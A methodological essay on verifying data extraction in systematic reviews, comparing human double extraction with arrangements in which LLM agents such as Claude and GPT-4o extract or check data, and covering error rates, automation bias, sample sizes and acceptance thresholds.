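Experienced researchers agree with each other more often than inexperienced ones do, but they still agree poorly. In the study by Tendal and colleagues, ten researchers extracted data from the same trials. Pairs of experienced methodologists agreed on 61% of trial results and 33% of pooled results, while pairs of PhD students agreed on 46% and 27%. An experienced verifier is therefore a sensible choice for outcome data but can't make up for a vague protocol.

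### What the standards require

Cochrane's standards, as listed by Li and colleagues, require at least two people to extract outcome data independently, with a process for resolving disagreements defined in advance. For study characteristics, such as the design and the participants, independent dual extraction is "highly desirable" but not mandatory. If discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, a third person can arbitrate. If that fails, the team should ask the study's authors, and report the disagreement if they can't resolve it.

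The US Institute of Medicine set a similar minimum in 2011. Mathes and colleagues quote its requirement that at least two researchers independently extract "quantitative and other critical data from each study".

The evidence for these rules is thin. Li and colleagues call it indirect and cite three studies. Only Buscemi and colleagues' small trial compared methods of checking. The other two studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Gøtzsche and colleagues, showed that errors are common in finished reviews, which is a reason to check but doesn't show how to check. The chapter leaves out the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, although Tianjing Li, the chapter's first author, led it. The trial appeared in 2019, the year the chapter was last updated, which may explain the omission.

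That trial weakens the case for extracting everything twice. The trial report concluded that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items, and Saldanha and colleagues suggested that reviewers reconsider whether to use it at all. Mathes and colleagues had already argued for concentrating the effort on data that affect a review's conclusions, such as its primary outcomes.

Verification may not be good enough for outcomes. The trial's overall error rates combine outcomes with easier items, which could hide a useful difference between the methods. If outcomes made up a third of the form, and independent extraction lowered their error rate by three percentage points and had no effect on anything else, the overall rate would fall by one point, which is the difference the trial found. Carroll and colleagues note that outcomes seem to produce the most errors, with rates as high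 as 77% in earlier work, so a better method would have the most to correct there.

Requiring dual extraction for outcomes is therefore reasonable, although nobody has shown that it is worth the extra time. There is less reason to require it for study characteristics. None of the three trials randomly assigned people to work without any check, so the evidence that a second person helps at all comes from before-and-after comparisons. Those comparisons all found fewer errors with a second person, and the reduction among the students was large, so removing the second person altogether would be hard to justify.

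The American standards may soon change. The National Academies are updating the 2011 version of *Finding What Works in Health Care* to reflect new methods and technology. Li is on the committee, which held a webinar on advances in evidence synthesis in February 2026, according to the National Academies' agenda.

Another mandatory Cochrane standard addresses some of the errors two extractors can share. It requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in their analysis with those in the original study. Li and colleagues recommend recording each study's main conclusions for this comparison. The check takes little time and can expose a swap that everyone on the team has made, which comparing the extraction forms again would not.

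## Putting people and agents together in the checking

The best-tested way to combine people with an extraction agent is to have a person verify the agent's entries. In the largest comparison so far, this gave an accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 89.0% when people did both the extraction and the verification. Other arrangements differ in how much people have to read and in which errors nobody sees.

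| Arrangement | What people read | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person verifies the agent's entries | Every entry, checked against the report | Entries that look right, and values the agent left out |
| A person extracts without seeing the agent's entries, and an adjudicator settles the differences | The whole report, then the differences | Mistakes that the person and the agent share |
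| The agent checks a person's entries | The whole report, then the agent's objections | Mistakes that the agent also overlooks |
| Two models extract, and a person settles their differences | Items on which the models differ | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person sees only the items the agent is unsure of | Uncertain items | Confident mistakes |

### A person verifies the agent's entries

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran the comparison in six ongoing reviews. This is the finished version of the study whose preliminary figures showed how concordance can mislead. In each review, one team worked by hand, with one person extracting the data and another verifying them. A second team prompted Claude to extract the data, and a person verified its entries. The adjudicators who settled the differences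 didn't know which method had produced each entry.

The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 items, on subjects such as bereavement care, hospital infections and nerve blocks for pain after surgery. The table also includes the error types and times from Gartlehner's March 2025 presentation.

| | Claude plus a verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
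| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with any error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Omissions | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data entered in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error was one that could lead to false conclusions if nobody corrected it. Omissions were the most common error with both methods and made up about 60% of the total.

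The difference of two percentage points is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals (90.4% to 91.6% with Claude, 88.3% to 89.6% without) are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but 35% of the items came from seven studies in a single review. The two teams also had different members. In preliminary results for two of the reviews, which Gartlehner presented in 2024, the error rate depended much more on the subject of the review than on the method. It was 5.5% with Claude and 6.5% without in a review of mental health programmes, and 13.6% with Claude and 15.4% without in the review of bereavement care. The safest conclusion is that Claude with a verifier did about as well as two people.

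It usually took less time too, with a median saving of 41 minutes per study. The exception was the review of nerve blocks, where the team using Claude took 85 minutes per study and the other team took 60. Gartlehner and colleagues also had trouble recording times consistently.

Both accuracy figures are probably too high. The two teams' entries agreed on 77.2% of items, and the adjudicators checked only the rest, so any mistake that both teams made counted as correct. The teams disagreed on the other 22.8%, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so at least 2.8% of items (about 260) were disagreements in which neither team was wrong.

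The study also can't show how many of Claude's errors the verifiers caught, because both methods included a human verifier and the adjudicators saw only the verified entries. An error rate of 9% after verification could mean that Claude got 18% of items wrong and the verifiers caught half of them, or that Claude got 10% wrong and they caught a tenth. Fabrication was the only type of error more common with Claude, at roughly 75 items compared with 47, and all of those entries had got past a verifier.

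The teams used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Newer models would probably make fewer errors for verifiers to find, but two studies that should test newer arrangements don't appear to have published results yet.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its two teams will extract data from 100 trials involving children, with 44 independent items per trial. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and test whether Claude can find and correct its own errors. Their adjudicator won't check items the teams agree on, so mistakes both teams make will again count as correct.

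In *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) plan a randomised trial. Some participants will each verify an AI tool's entries alone, while the others will follow the stricter method of extracting the data in duplicate. Both groups will record event counts and group sizes from ten trials, data in which human extractors often make mistakes.

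### The agent as second extractor

In independent dual extraction, an agent can replace one of the two people. The remaining person extracts the data without seeing the agent's entries, so the agent can't influence what that person writes down.

Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, tested GPT-4o on 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. They decided in advance that, to qualify as a second extractor, the model had to get at least 80% of answers right and give false information in fewer than 10%. It got 92.4% right and gave false information in 5.2%. The work took 3.5 hours, compared with 25 to 30 hours for the human extractors.

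Jensen and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 5.2% error rate with the human error rates of 17.7% and 14.5% from Buscemi and colleagues' trial, but the comparison is unfair to the people. The human rates include omissions, while the 5.2% excludes incomplete or missing answers. Counting those answers raises GPT-4o's rate to 7.6%. The two studies also used different articles and marking rules. The 17.7% is the error rate after a second person had verified the entries, although Jensen and colleagues describe it as the rate for one person alone.

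*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tested Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 articles. Both tools had precision and recall of around 90%, although the marking was lenient and accepted answers with one missing data point. The paper proposes that one person and an AI tool extract the data and a second person settles the differences.

Neither study tested the full arrangement, so nobody knows how many errors it leaves. The number depends mainly on how often the person and the agent make the same mistake. There is some reason for optimism, because the models in Kosuri and colleagues' test exposed mistakes and gaps in data that two people had extracted independently.

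The arrangement also works only if the two sets of entries are independent. Macnamara (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* that repeatedly adjusting a prompt may train the model to agree with the person using it. If an extractor rewrites the prompt until the agent's answers match their own, the agent will reproduce the extractor's misreadings. Reviewers can avoid this by refining the prompt on a few pilot papers and then leaving it unchanged, as the researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan to do.

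### The agent checks a person's entries

An agent can also look for errors after people have finished extracting data. Gartlehner reports that in the early test of Claude 2 on ten trials, the model's answers exposed 21 minor errors among 160 items that people had extracted. In one, somebody had entered the standard deviation of illness duration as 1.1 years instead of 11.1.

Some review teams already work this way. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a 2026 review, two people extracted the data independently and then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cross-check their extractions. They finished extracting before they looked at the model's output, to reduce the risk from hallucinations.

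This order protects people's first reading of the report, but it adds work because somebody also has to investigate each objection, and many will be wrong. In Kosuri and colleagues' test, the models and the human data were at fault about equally often, so an agent checking those human entries would have raised about as many false alarms as valid objections. It would also have flagged many differences where neither side was clearly wrong. No controlled trial seems to have measured how many errors this kind of check removes.

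### Why two runs of one model are not independent

Running the same agent twice is a weak form of dual extraction because both runs use the same model, prompt and converted text, and differ only through randomness in how the model generates its answer. If the parsing software has dropped a table, neither run can read it. If the model consistently misapplies a definition, it will probably do so both times.

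Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of getting an item wrong, and this probability varies from item to item. If the random choices in the two runs are unrelated, the chance that both runs get a typical item wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average error rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the error rate varies between items. If all items were equally hard, the variance would be zero and only the first term would remain.

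For example, an agent might get 1% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones wrong, on a form where 90% of the items are easy. Its overall error rate is then 6.9%. If all items were equally hard, two runs would both be wrong on 0.5% of items, but here they are both wrong on 3.6%. More than half of the errors in one run therefore occur again in the other.

The physiology test by Romanov and colleagues shows the same pattern. Their models got 4.4% of items wrong in all five runs. If the errors had been unrelated, this would have happened for only about 1 item in 25,000 at the models' average error rates.

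Repeating an extraction exposes some errors. When Gartlehner and colleagues repeated the Claude 2 test four weeks later, the error rate was similar (3.1%, compared with 3.7% the first time), but only one item was wrong both times. Those trials were easy to extract, though, and 160 items are too few to show how often errors on hard items recur.

Repeated runs of the same model also tend to disagree most about information that an article doesn't report. Jensen and colleagues compared two GPT-4o sessions on the trials of exercise. The answers received the same rating 98.2% of the time when the article reported the information, but only 77.2% when it didn't. These figures may overstate how stable the answers were, because two different false answers counted as agreement.

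### Two models extract, and a person sees the disagreements

Models from different companies are a better pair, but they still share many errors. Vivekanantha and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 items from studies of repeat knee surgery. GPT-5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer on 56 items and Gemini on 58. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 8 items, but both failed on 45.

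The two models may make some of the same errors because some articles are hard for any reader and both models received the same prompt. A mistake in the reference standard would also count against both models, and the strict marking of incomplete answers adds to the overlap in errors. The models gave the same answer for 342 items, and 27 of these shared answers were incomplete. A person who checked only the 42 items on which the models differed would have missed all 27.

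The overlap was smaller between Elicit and GPT-4o, which made errors on the same 4 of 90 items. Chance alone would have produced one or two such overlaps. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports that all four items involved data in tables. The tools made the same error on only one of them, so a person comparing their answers would have seen them disagree on the other three.

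In *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 items from each of 17 publications about prostate cancer trials, a total of 391 answers. To try to resolve disagreements, each model checked the other's answer against the original text.

| Result | Answers | Accuracy |
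|---|---|---|
| The models agreed at first | 342 | 94% |
| The models agreed after checking each other's answers | 25 | 76% |
| The models still disagreed | 24 | 18% for GPT-4-turbo, 45% for Claude 3 Opus |

If a person had correctly settled all 49 of the original disagreements, about 21 wrong answers would have remained, or 5% of all answers. Each model working alone got about 10% or 11% wrong, so a person checking one answer in eight would have removed about half of the errors. Letting the models settle 25 of the disagreements would have roughly halved the person's work but left about six more errors.

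The answers on which the models agreed from the start had 100% precision and 92% recall, so almost all of their shared errors were values that both had missed. Agreement between two models is good evidence that neither has invented a number, but much weaker evidence that a number neither found is absent from the report.

### Sending only uncertain items to a person

A single agent can also use the model's confidence in each answer to decide which items a person sees. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, tested this at the software company Evidence Prime. They used one set of data to set a confidence threshold for each kind of item, then applied the thresholds to 272 new items. The system accepted 116 items without a check, sent 154 to a person to verify, and hid 2 so that a person would enter them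 from scratch.

The overall accuracy was 98.2%, but Nowak and colleagues simulated the human checking and assumed that people would correct every error they saw. All five remaining errors were therefore among the 116 items that nobody would have checked, where accuracy was 95.7%. With so few items, the true error rate among unchecked entries could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

They also assumed how much effort each task takes, counting manual entry of a value as 1 unit, verifying a correct entry as 0.25, and verifying and correcting a wrong entry as 1.25. By this measure, the system needed 75.2% less effort than manual entry. Most of that saving comes from having a model fill in the form, since having a person verify every item would already have saved 63%. Having people check only the uncertain items reduced the remaining effort by a third.

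The effort figures also show how many mistakes the model made. An average of 0.248 units across 272 items comes to 67.5 units. The two manual entries took 2 units and the 154 checks took at least 38.5, leaving 27 units for correcting 27 wrong entries. The same calculation for the case where every item is checked gives 33 wrong entries in total, so the model was right on about 88% of items before any check.

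The table uses these numbers to show how many of the 272 entries would remain wrong if people caught only some of the errors they saw, rather than all of them. It assumes that people enter the two hidden items correctly.

| Errors that people catch | Wrong entries when people see only uncertain items | Wrong entries when people see every item |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 (1.8%) | 0 |
| 60% | 16 (5.8%) | 13 (4.9%) |
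| 25% | 25 (9.3%) | 25 (9.1%) |

The last row is close to what human verifiers achieved in the trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant. If verification is that weak, skipping the confident items lets through almost no additional errors, because people would have missed most of the errors in those items anyway. A team in that position would gain more from better verification than from checking more items.

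### Whether people trust the agent too much

Verification fails if people accept whatever the agent has entered. People show automation bias when they favour an automated system's answer over better information, and automation complacency when they stop checking it properly. Macnamara argues that both could affect data extraction. Even an agent that only highlights passages might lead a researcher to neglect the rest of the article. Her evidence comes from other tasks, and she calls for an experiment that randomly assigns skilled researchers to work with AI in different roles or without it.

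The closest existing experiment used company reports instead of research articles. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
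| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

People caught most errors that they could find by comparing the number with the right cell, but they missed most of those that required applying a definition. A similar miss in a systematic review would be accepting a per-protocol result when the protocol calls for intention-to-treat.

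People probably missed many of the errors because they found the rules difficult, not only because they trusted the AI too much. One table came with a correct figure that people could recognise as correct only if they understood the rules, and just 21% accepted it. Most would have accepted it if they had simply trusted the AI. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because no group worked without suggestions.

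People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for high accuracy didn't help, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

Beck and colleagues also found that people reported fewer errors when they had to type in the correct figure. They present this as a drawback of the extra effort, but people also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The experiment therefore gives review teams little reason to drop the requirement.

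Tests on research articles are more encouraging, though most are tiny. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials, half the time with suggestions from an AI model called LEADS. Their accuracy was 85% with the suggestions and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance with about 360 tasks under each condition. They took 83 seconds per task with the suggestions and 114 without. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a similar advantage for two people who corrected an AI system's entries, but each worked on only ten studies.

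The comparison in six reviews is stronger evidence. If verifiers had accepted Claude's entries without much thought, the entries would probably have been less accurate than those of the human teams, unless Claude was already as accurate as two people. The extra fabricated entries suggest that verifiers may have relied too much on Claude in some cases, but not enough to cancel the benefits.

Better models could make over-reliance worse. Beck and colleagues cite research on other tasks in which people relied more on algorithms that had performed well. A verifier who finds one error in every ten entries has a reason to keep looking, but may stop if the rate falls to one in every hundred. Teams could reduce this risk by hiding the agent's value until the verifier has found the answer in the report, but they would lose much of the time saved.

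### Which arrangement suits which items

No study has compared all these arrangements on the same reports, so the choices below rest partly on what is known about each kind of error.

| Items | Suggested arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author, year and journal | Two different models extract, and a person settles disagreements | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got all 32 study-identification items right. |
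| Study design, participants and treatments | The agent extracts, and a person verifies every entry | This did about as well as two people in six reviews. |
| Numbers for the meta-analysis | A person extracts without seeing the agent's entries, and a second person adjudicates | An error here can change the result, and a wrong group or time point can look convincing. |
| Entries marked "not reported" | A person searches the report and its supplements again | Two models often miss the same value. |
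| Judgements | Two people answer before seeing the agent's answer | People miss many errors that depend on definitions. |

The recommendation for outcome numbers needs the most justification, because it gives up much of the time an agent could save. Gartlehner and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when a person only verified Claude's entries. But their human teams also used single extraction plus verification, so the study doesn't show that an agent with a verifier matches independent dual extraction, which Cochrane requires for outcomes. Their overall figures also combine outcomes with easier items. If Peng and colleagues find that verified AI entries are as accurate as double extraction for event counts and group sizes, there will be good reason to use the faster method for those items too.

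For now, using an agent as the second extractor is a reasonable compromise for teams that can't afford two full human extractions. The person still reads each report for the numbers that matter, and the adjudicator needs to check only differences and blank items. A team with two human extractors can add the agent as a third, because comparing its answers with theirs may reveal a mistake both people made.

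For the remaining items, how much to check depends on the consequences of an error. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak likewise propose three levels of automation for different kinds of data. A wrong journal name is embarrassing but harmless, so a team might accept the agent's confident answers unchecked. A drug's dose is also usually easy to copy, but a person should verify it if the review compares high and low doses, because one wrong entry can put a trial in the wrong group.

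## Testing an agent on a particular review and deciding whether to accept it

An extraction agent's accuracy can differ greatly from one set of studies to another. A team that wants to rely on an agent therefore has to decide what result would be good enough, then test the agent on the team's own studies. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 items could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

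### Running the test

1. Choose about ten studies for writing the prompts, and leave them out of the test.
2. Fix the model version, prompts and parsing software, and write down the highest acceptable error rate for each kind of item.
3. Draw test items at random from the other studies, with enough items of each kind and from difficult reports as well as easy ones.
4. Have two people extract those items independently, without seeing the agent's entries, and settle their differences.
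5. Put both sets of entries in the same format. An adjudicator who doesn't know which set came from the agent then compares them and goes back to the report for every disagreement.
6. Have the adjudicator check a random sample of the items on which the two sets agree.
7. Grade every error by severity.

Prompts nearly always look better on the studies used to write them. Lagisz and colleagues revised each of 90 Elicit prompts up to five times, until it gave the right answer for at least 7 of 8 papers. Seventy prompts passed, but only 48 of them passed again on eight new papers. Chance probably explains part of the drop. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least 7 of 8 papers right about half the time, and each revision gives it another chance to pass. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* includes three articles used for writing prompts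 among the 24 in its assessment, which may slightly inflate its results.

Sampling by kind of item prevents easy items from dominating the test. When Li, Mathrani and Susnjak checked a model's marking by hand, they sampled up to 30 entries from each combination of model, extraction method and kind of data, 900 in all. A review team could sample study characteristics, event counts, scores, judgements and entries marked "not reported" separately. To get an overall error rate, it then has to weight the error rate for each kind of item by that kind's share of the form. Suppose outcomes make up 20% of the form but half of the sample, and the agent gets wrong 10% of outcomes and 2% of other items. The sample's error rate is 6%, but the rate for the whole form is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%.

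An entry's wording can reveal that it came from the agent. In the planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the verifier will remove remarks that do this, such as an explanation that the model gave a median because it couldn't find a mean.

Gartlehner describes a thorough way to adjudicate disagreements. One person compares the entries, checks the articles, and decides who made each error and how serious it was. A second person reviews every disagreement, and a third settles any differences between the first two. The adjudicators can also decide that neither side was wrong, usually because the item's definition was vague. If the team then rewrites the definition, it needs to test the new version on new studies.

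The team can grade the severity of errors with the scale from CESAR, a Cochrane project that is testing AI tools in updates of Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* distinguishes major errors from moderate errors, which may affect how people interpret the data but don't lead to wrong conclusions, and from inconsequential differences, which most likely affect neither interpretation nor conclusions.

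One mistake can also cause several others. An agent that picks the wrong primary outcome will probably get its time point and result wrong too. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 protocol counts only the first of these errors, and treats 44 of its 70 items per study as independent. This sensibly measures how often the agent makes a mistake, but a team that wants to know how much of its table is wrong needs to count every error.

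### When the human entries are wrong

Suppose an agent gets 4% of items wrong and the human reference gets 10% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is

$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.90) = 13.6\%$$

The agent's entries and the human entries can disagree on up to 13.6% of items, or on 13.2% if they always match when both are wrong. A team that treated the human entries as correct would therefore estimate the agent's error rate at more than three times its true value.

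Adjudicating the disagreements corrects this only if the agent and the people rarely make the same mistake. The table compares two cases for 1,000 items. In both cases, the agent gets 40 wrong and the people get 100 wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Half of the agent's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 864 | 880 |
| Only the agent wrong | 36 | 20 |
| Only the people wrong | 96 | 80 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 4 | 0 |
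| Both wrong, with the same answer | 0 | 20 |
| Agent's error rate if the people are assumed right | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Agent's error rate after adjudicating disagreements | 4.0% | 2.0% |

In the last column, adjudication finds only half of the agent's errors, because the other 20 are among the 900 items on which the two sets agree. Checking 100 of those agreements would reveal about two errors on average. If the team found two, it would estimate that 2% of the 900 agreements, or 18 items, are wrong. Adding the 20 known errors gives an error rate of 3.8%, close to the true 4%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in 100 are compatible with about 2 to 63 errors in the 900, and about one sample in ten would contain no errors.

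Human reference data vary widely in quality. In the first test of Claude 2, the 160 human entries contained 21 minor errors. If the researchers had trusted those entries, they could have counted as many as 27 errors by the model (17%) instead of 6 (4%). Lagisz and colleagues found only eight errors in their human data, fewer than 1% of the values. Most of their items were about study design and reporting, none were effect sizes, and two people had extracted or checked the data.

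### How many items to test

If an agent makes no errors in $n$ independent items, the upper 95% limit for its true error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent extracts 300 items without a mistake, a team can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.0%, because an agent with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. The table shows how many items a team needs to check to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below a given limit.

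| Errors found | Items needed for a 5% limit | Items needed for a 2% limit | Items needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

These numbers apply separately to each kind of item the team wants to decide on. If the team divides 300 items equally among five kinds and the agent makes no errors on one kind, its true error rate for that kind could still be nearly 5%.

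The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated, but items from the same paper tend to go wrong together. A common correction divides the number of items by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of items from each paper and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 for no clustering to 1 when all the items in a paper are right or wrong together. If $\rho$ is 0.1, taking 20 items from each of 15 papers is worth only about 103 independent items, and a perfect score leaves a possible error rate of about 3%. Taking 5 items from each of 60 papers is worth about 214, which lowers the limit to 1.4%. So it is better to take a few items from many papers.

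Allowing for clustering can greatly change a study's expected precision. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 protocol sets a sample of 4,400 items and gives an expected confidence interval about 7 percentage points wide around a proportion of 83%. If the items were independent, the interval would be about 2 points wide, and about 440 items would be enough for a 7-point interval. Either the researchers allowed generously for clustering or they made the calculation for a smaller sample.

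A small review may not have enough material for a test. A review of 15 studies with 20 items each has only 300 items, so people would have to extract the whole review by hand to test the agent. They might as well use the human entries and keep the agent as an extra check. Testing saves more work in large reviews, and in living reviews, which teams update as new studies appear.

### From items to studies

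A low error rate per item can still mean several errors in every study. The comparison of Claude with human extractors by Gartlehner and colleagues covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, or about 148 per study. After a person had verified Claude's entries, 2.5% of items still had a major error:

$$148 \times 0.025 = 3.7$$

That is nearly four major errors per study, compared with about four for the human-only method. If the error rate were the same in every study, the seven studies that supplied 35% of the items would have about 12 major errors each, and the others about 3 each.

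Most of these items never enter a meta-analysis. If each study contributes eight numbers to the pooled results, an error rate of 2.5% means one error in every five studies on average. The error rate for those eight numbers could be higher than the average for the whole form, so the team should measure it separately.

### Which errors would change the result

Before deciding how much error to accept, the team can find out how much its meta-analysis can tolerate. If an error moves one trial's log risk ratio by $\delta$ and doesn't change its weight, the pooled log risk ratio moves by

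$$\frac{w_i}{\sum w}\,\delta$$

where $w_i$ is that trial's weight and $\sum w$ is the total. The effect therefore depends on both the trial's weight and the size of the mistake. Here is an invented meta-analysis of a drug to prevent a complication after surgery.

| Trial | Drug | Placebo | Risk ratio | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 300 | 45 of 300 | 0.67 | 57% |
| B | 8 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.57 | 16% |
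| C | 12 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 0.80 | 20% |
| D | 3 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0.43 | 6% |

The team inserts one plausible error at a time, reruns the analysis and then restores the correct data.

| Error inserted | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| Trial D: 4 events on the drug instead of 3 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| Trial A: 54 events on placebo instead of 45 | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.81 |
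| Trial A left out | 0.64 | 0.39 to 1.06 |
| Trial D: groups swapped | 0.73 | 0.53 to 1.02 |
| Trial A: groups swapped | 1.04 | 0.75 to 1.45 |

Trial A's counts need careful checking. Swapping the groups in Trial D is enough to make the result lose statistical significance, even though that trial has only 6% of the weight. A miscounted event in Trial D hardly matters. So the team should rank the possible errors in each trial by how much they would change the result, and spend the most effort on making sure the numbers are matched to the right groups.

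The local test provides realistic error rates for this exercise. Swapping the groups in trial A, B or D makes this result lose significance, but if they are swapped in C, it narrowly remains significant. If the agent swaps the groups in 2% of trials, the chance that at least one of A, B and D is affected is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 6%. For larger analyses, software can rerun the meta-analysis a thousand times, each time inserting random errors of the kinds and at the rates found in the test. The team can then count how often the result's direction or significance changes. It should repeat the exercise with the upper limits of the error rates, because a small test could easily have missed a rare swap.

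At the protocol stage, a team has no data of its own yet, so it can run this analysis on data from an earlier version of the review or a similar published meta-analysis, then repeat it once it has its own data.

### How good is good enough

Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job*, an article for Cochrane, that the field has no consensus on how well an AI tool must perform or how confident users should be that it performs that well. The CESAR project had to set its own limits for dropping a tool, and two accounts of the project give different limits for data extraction.

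| Measure | Limits given by Flemyng | Limits given by Gartlehner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Drop below 92%, or if the upper confidence limit is below 97% | Drop below 90%, or if the upper confidence limit is below 98% |
| Major errors | Drop above 3%, or if the upper confidence limit is above 2% | Drop above 3%, or if the upper confidence limit is above 2.5% |

Human extractors would also fail these tests. In the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, sensitivity was 86.5% for the human teams and 89.4% for Claude with a verifier, both below the lower of the two minimum values. These minimums come from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis, and people seem to expect more of AI than human extractors achieve.

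The rule for major errors has a problem too. CESAR's second limit is meant to remove a tool only if even the most optimistic estimate falls short. The optimistic end of the confidence interval is the upper one for sensitivity but the lower one for errors. Taken literally, the rule would remove a tool that made no major errors in 100 items, because its upper limit would be 3.6%.

A team deciding whether to leave entries unchecked should still use the upper limit for errors, because the team wants to avoid trusting a bad tool, whereas CESAR is meant to avoid dropping a promising one too early. If the upper limit is below the maximum the team set, it can accept the entries. If the lower limit is above the maximum, the agent has failed. If the maximum falls between the two limits, the test was too small to decide, and people should keep verifying the entries while the team tests more items.

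Gartlehner asks whether an agent should have to beat human extractors or only match them. The case for matching is that if the team's own extractors would make just as many serious errors, rejecting the agent slows the review without making it more accurate. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study in the six reviews, which would come to about 41 hours on a review of 60 studies. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, make a similar point about rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone and has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An imperfect AI tool could still be useful there as a second screener.

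One argument for requiring agents to perform better than people is that their errors can be systematic. A tired person may misread one table, but an agent that misunderstands a definition can make the same mistake in every trial and so bias the pooled result. If many teams use the same model, the mistake can also recur across reviews that readers think of as independent. Matching human performance is also a low standard, because finished reviews already contain errors that change some of their conclusions.

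It is also hard to prove that an agent is as accurate as people. Suppose both make major errors on 3% of items, and the team wants to rule out that the agent's error rate is more than one percentage point higher. A standard calculation, with a one-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, requires about 3,600 independent items for each method. Few reviews have that many, so setting a fixed maximum error rate for the agent is usually more practical.

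Matching human performance is a reasonable requirement for entries that a person will verify, provided the team compares major errors separately. For outcome numbers that nobody will check, the agent should do clearly better than people, because without that check the team loses its main chance to notice a repeated mistake.

### Model updates, reruns and memorised papers

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested. When Lagisz and colleagues repeated their extraction after Elicit's switch to high-accuracy mode, they attributed 94 of the changed values to the tool's misinterpretations. Of these, 60 changed from right to wrong, 26 changed from wrong to right, and 8 were wrong both times. An update presented as an improvement can therefore make a particular review's data worse.

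The team should record the exact model version and run the agent on the test studies again after any update. The rerun is quick because the adjudicated reference already exists and people need to check only the answers that changed. But if the team revises the prompts to fix the errors it finds, it has used those studies for development and needs new ones for the next test.

Repeating the extraction without an update measures how much the answers vary by chance. The accuracies that Gartlehner (2023) reports for three runs of the Claude 2 test correspond to 5 to 8 errors in 160 items. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* ran each extraction ten times and recorded, for each item, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. CESAR also plans ten runs, all within a day. Repeating the runs a week and a month later, as in the Claude Sonnet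 4.6 protocol, can reveal changes that the provider didn't announce.

If the review will use a single run, the team should judge the agent on a typical run and not on the best of ten.

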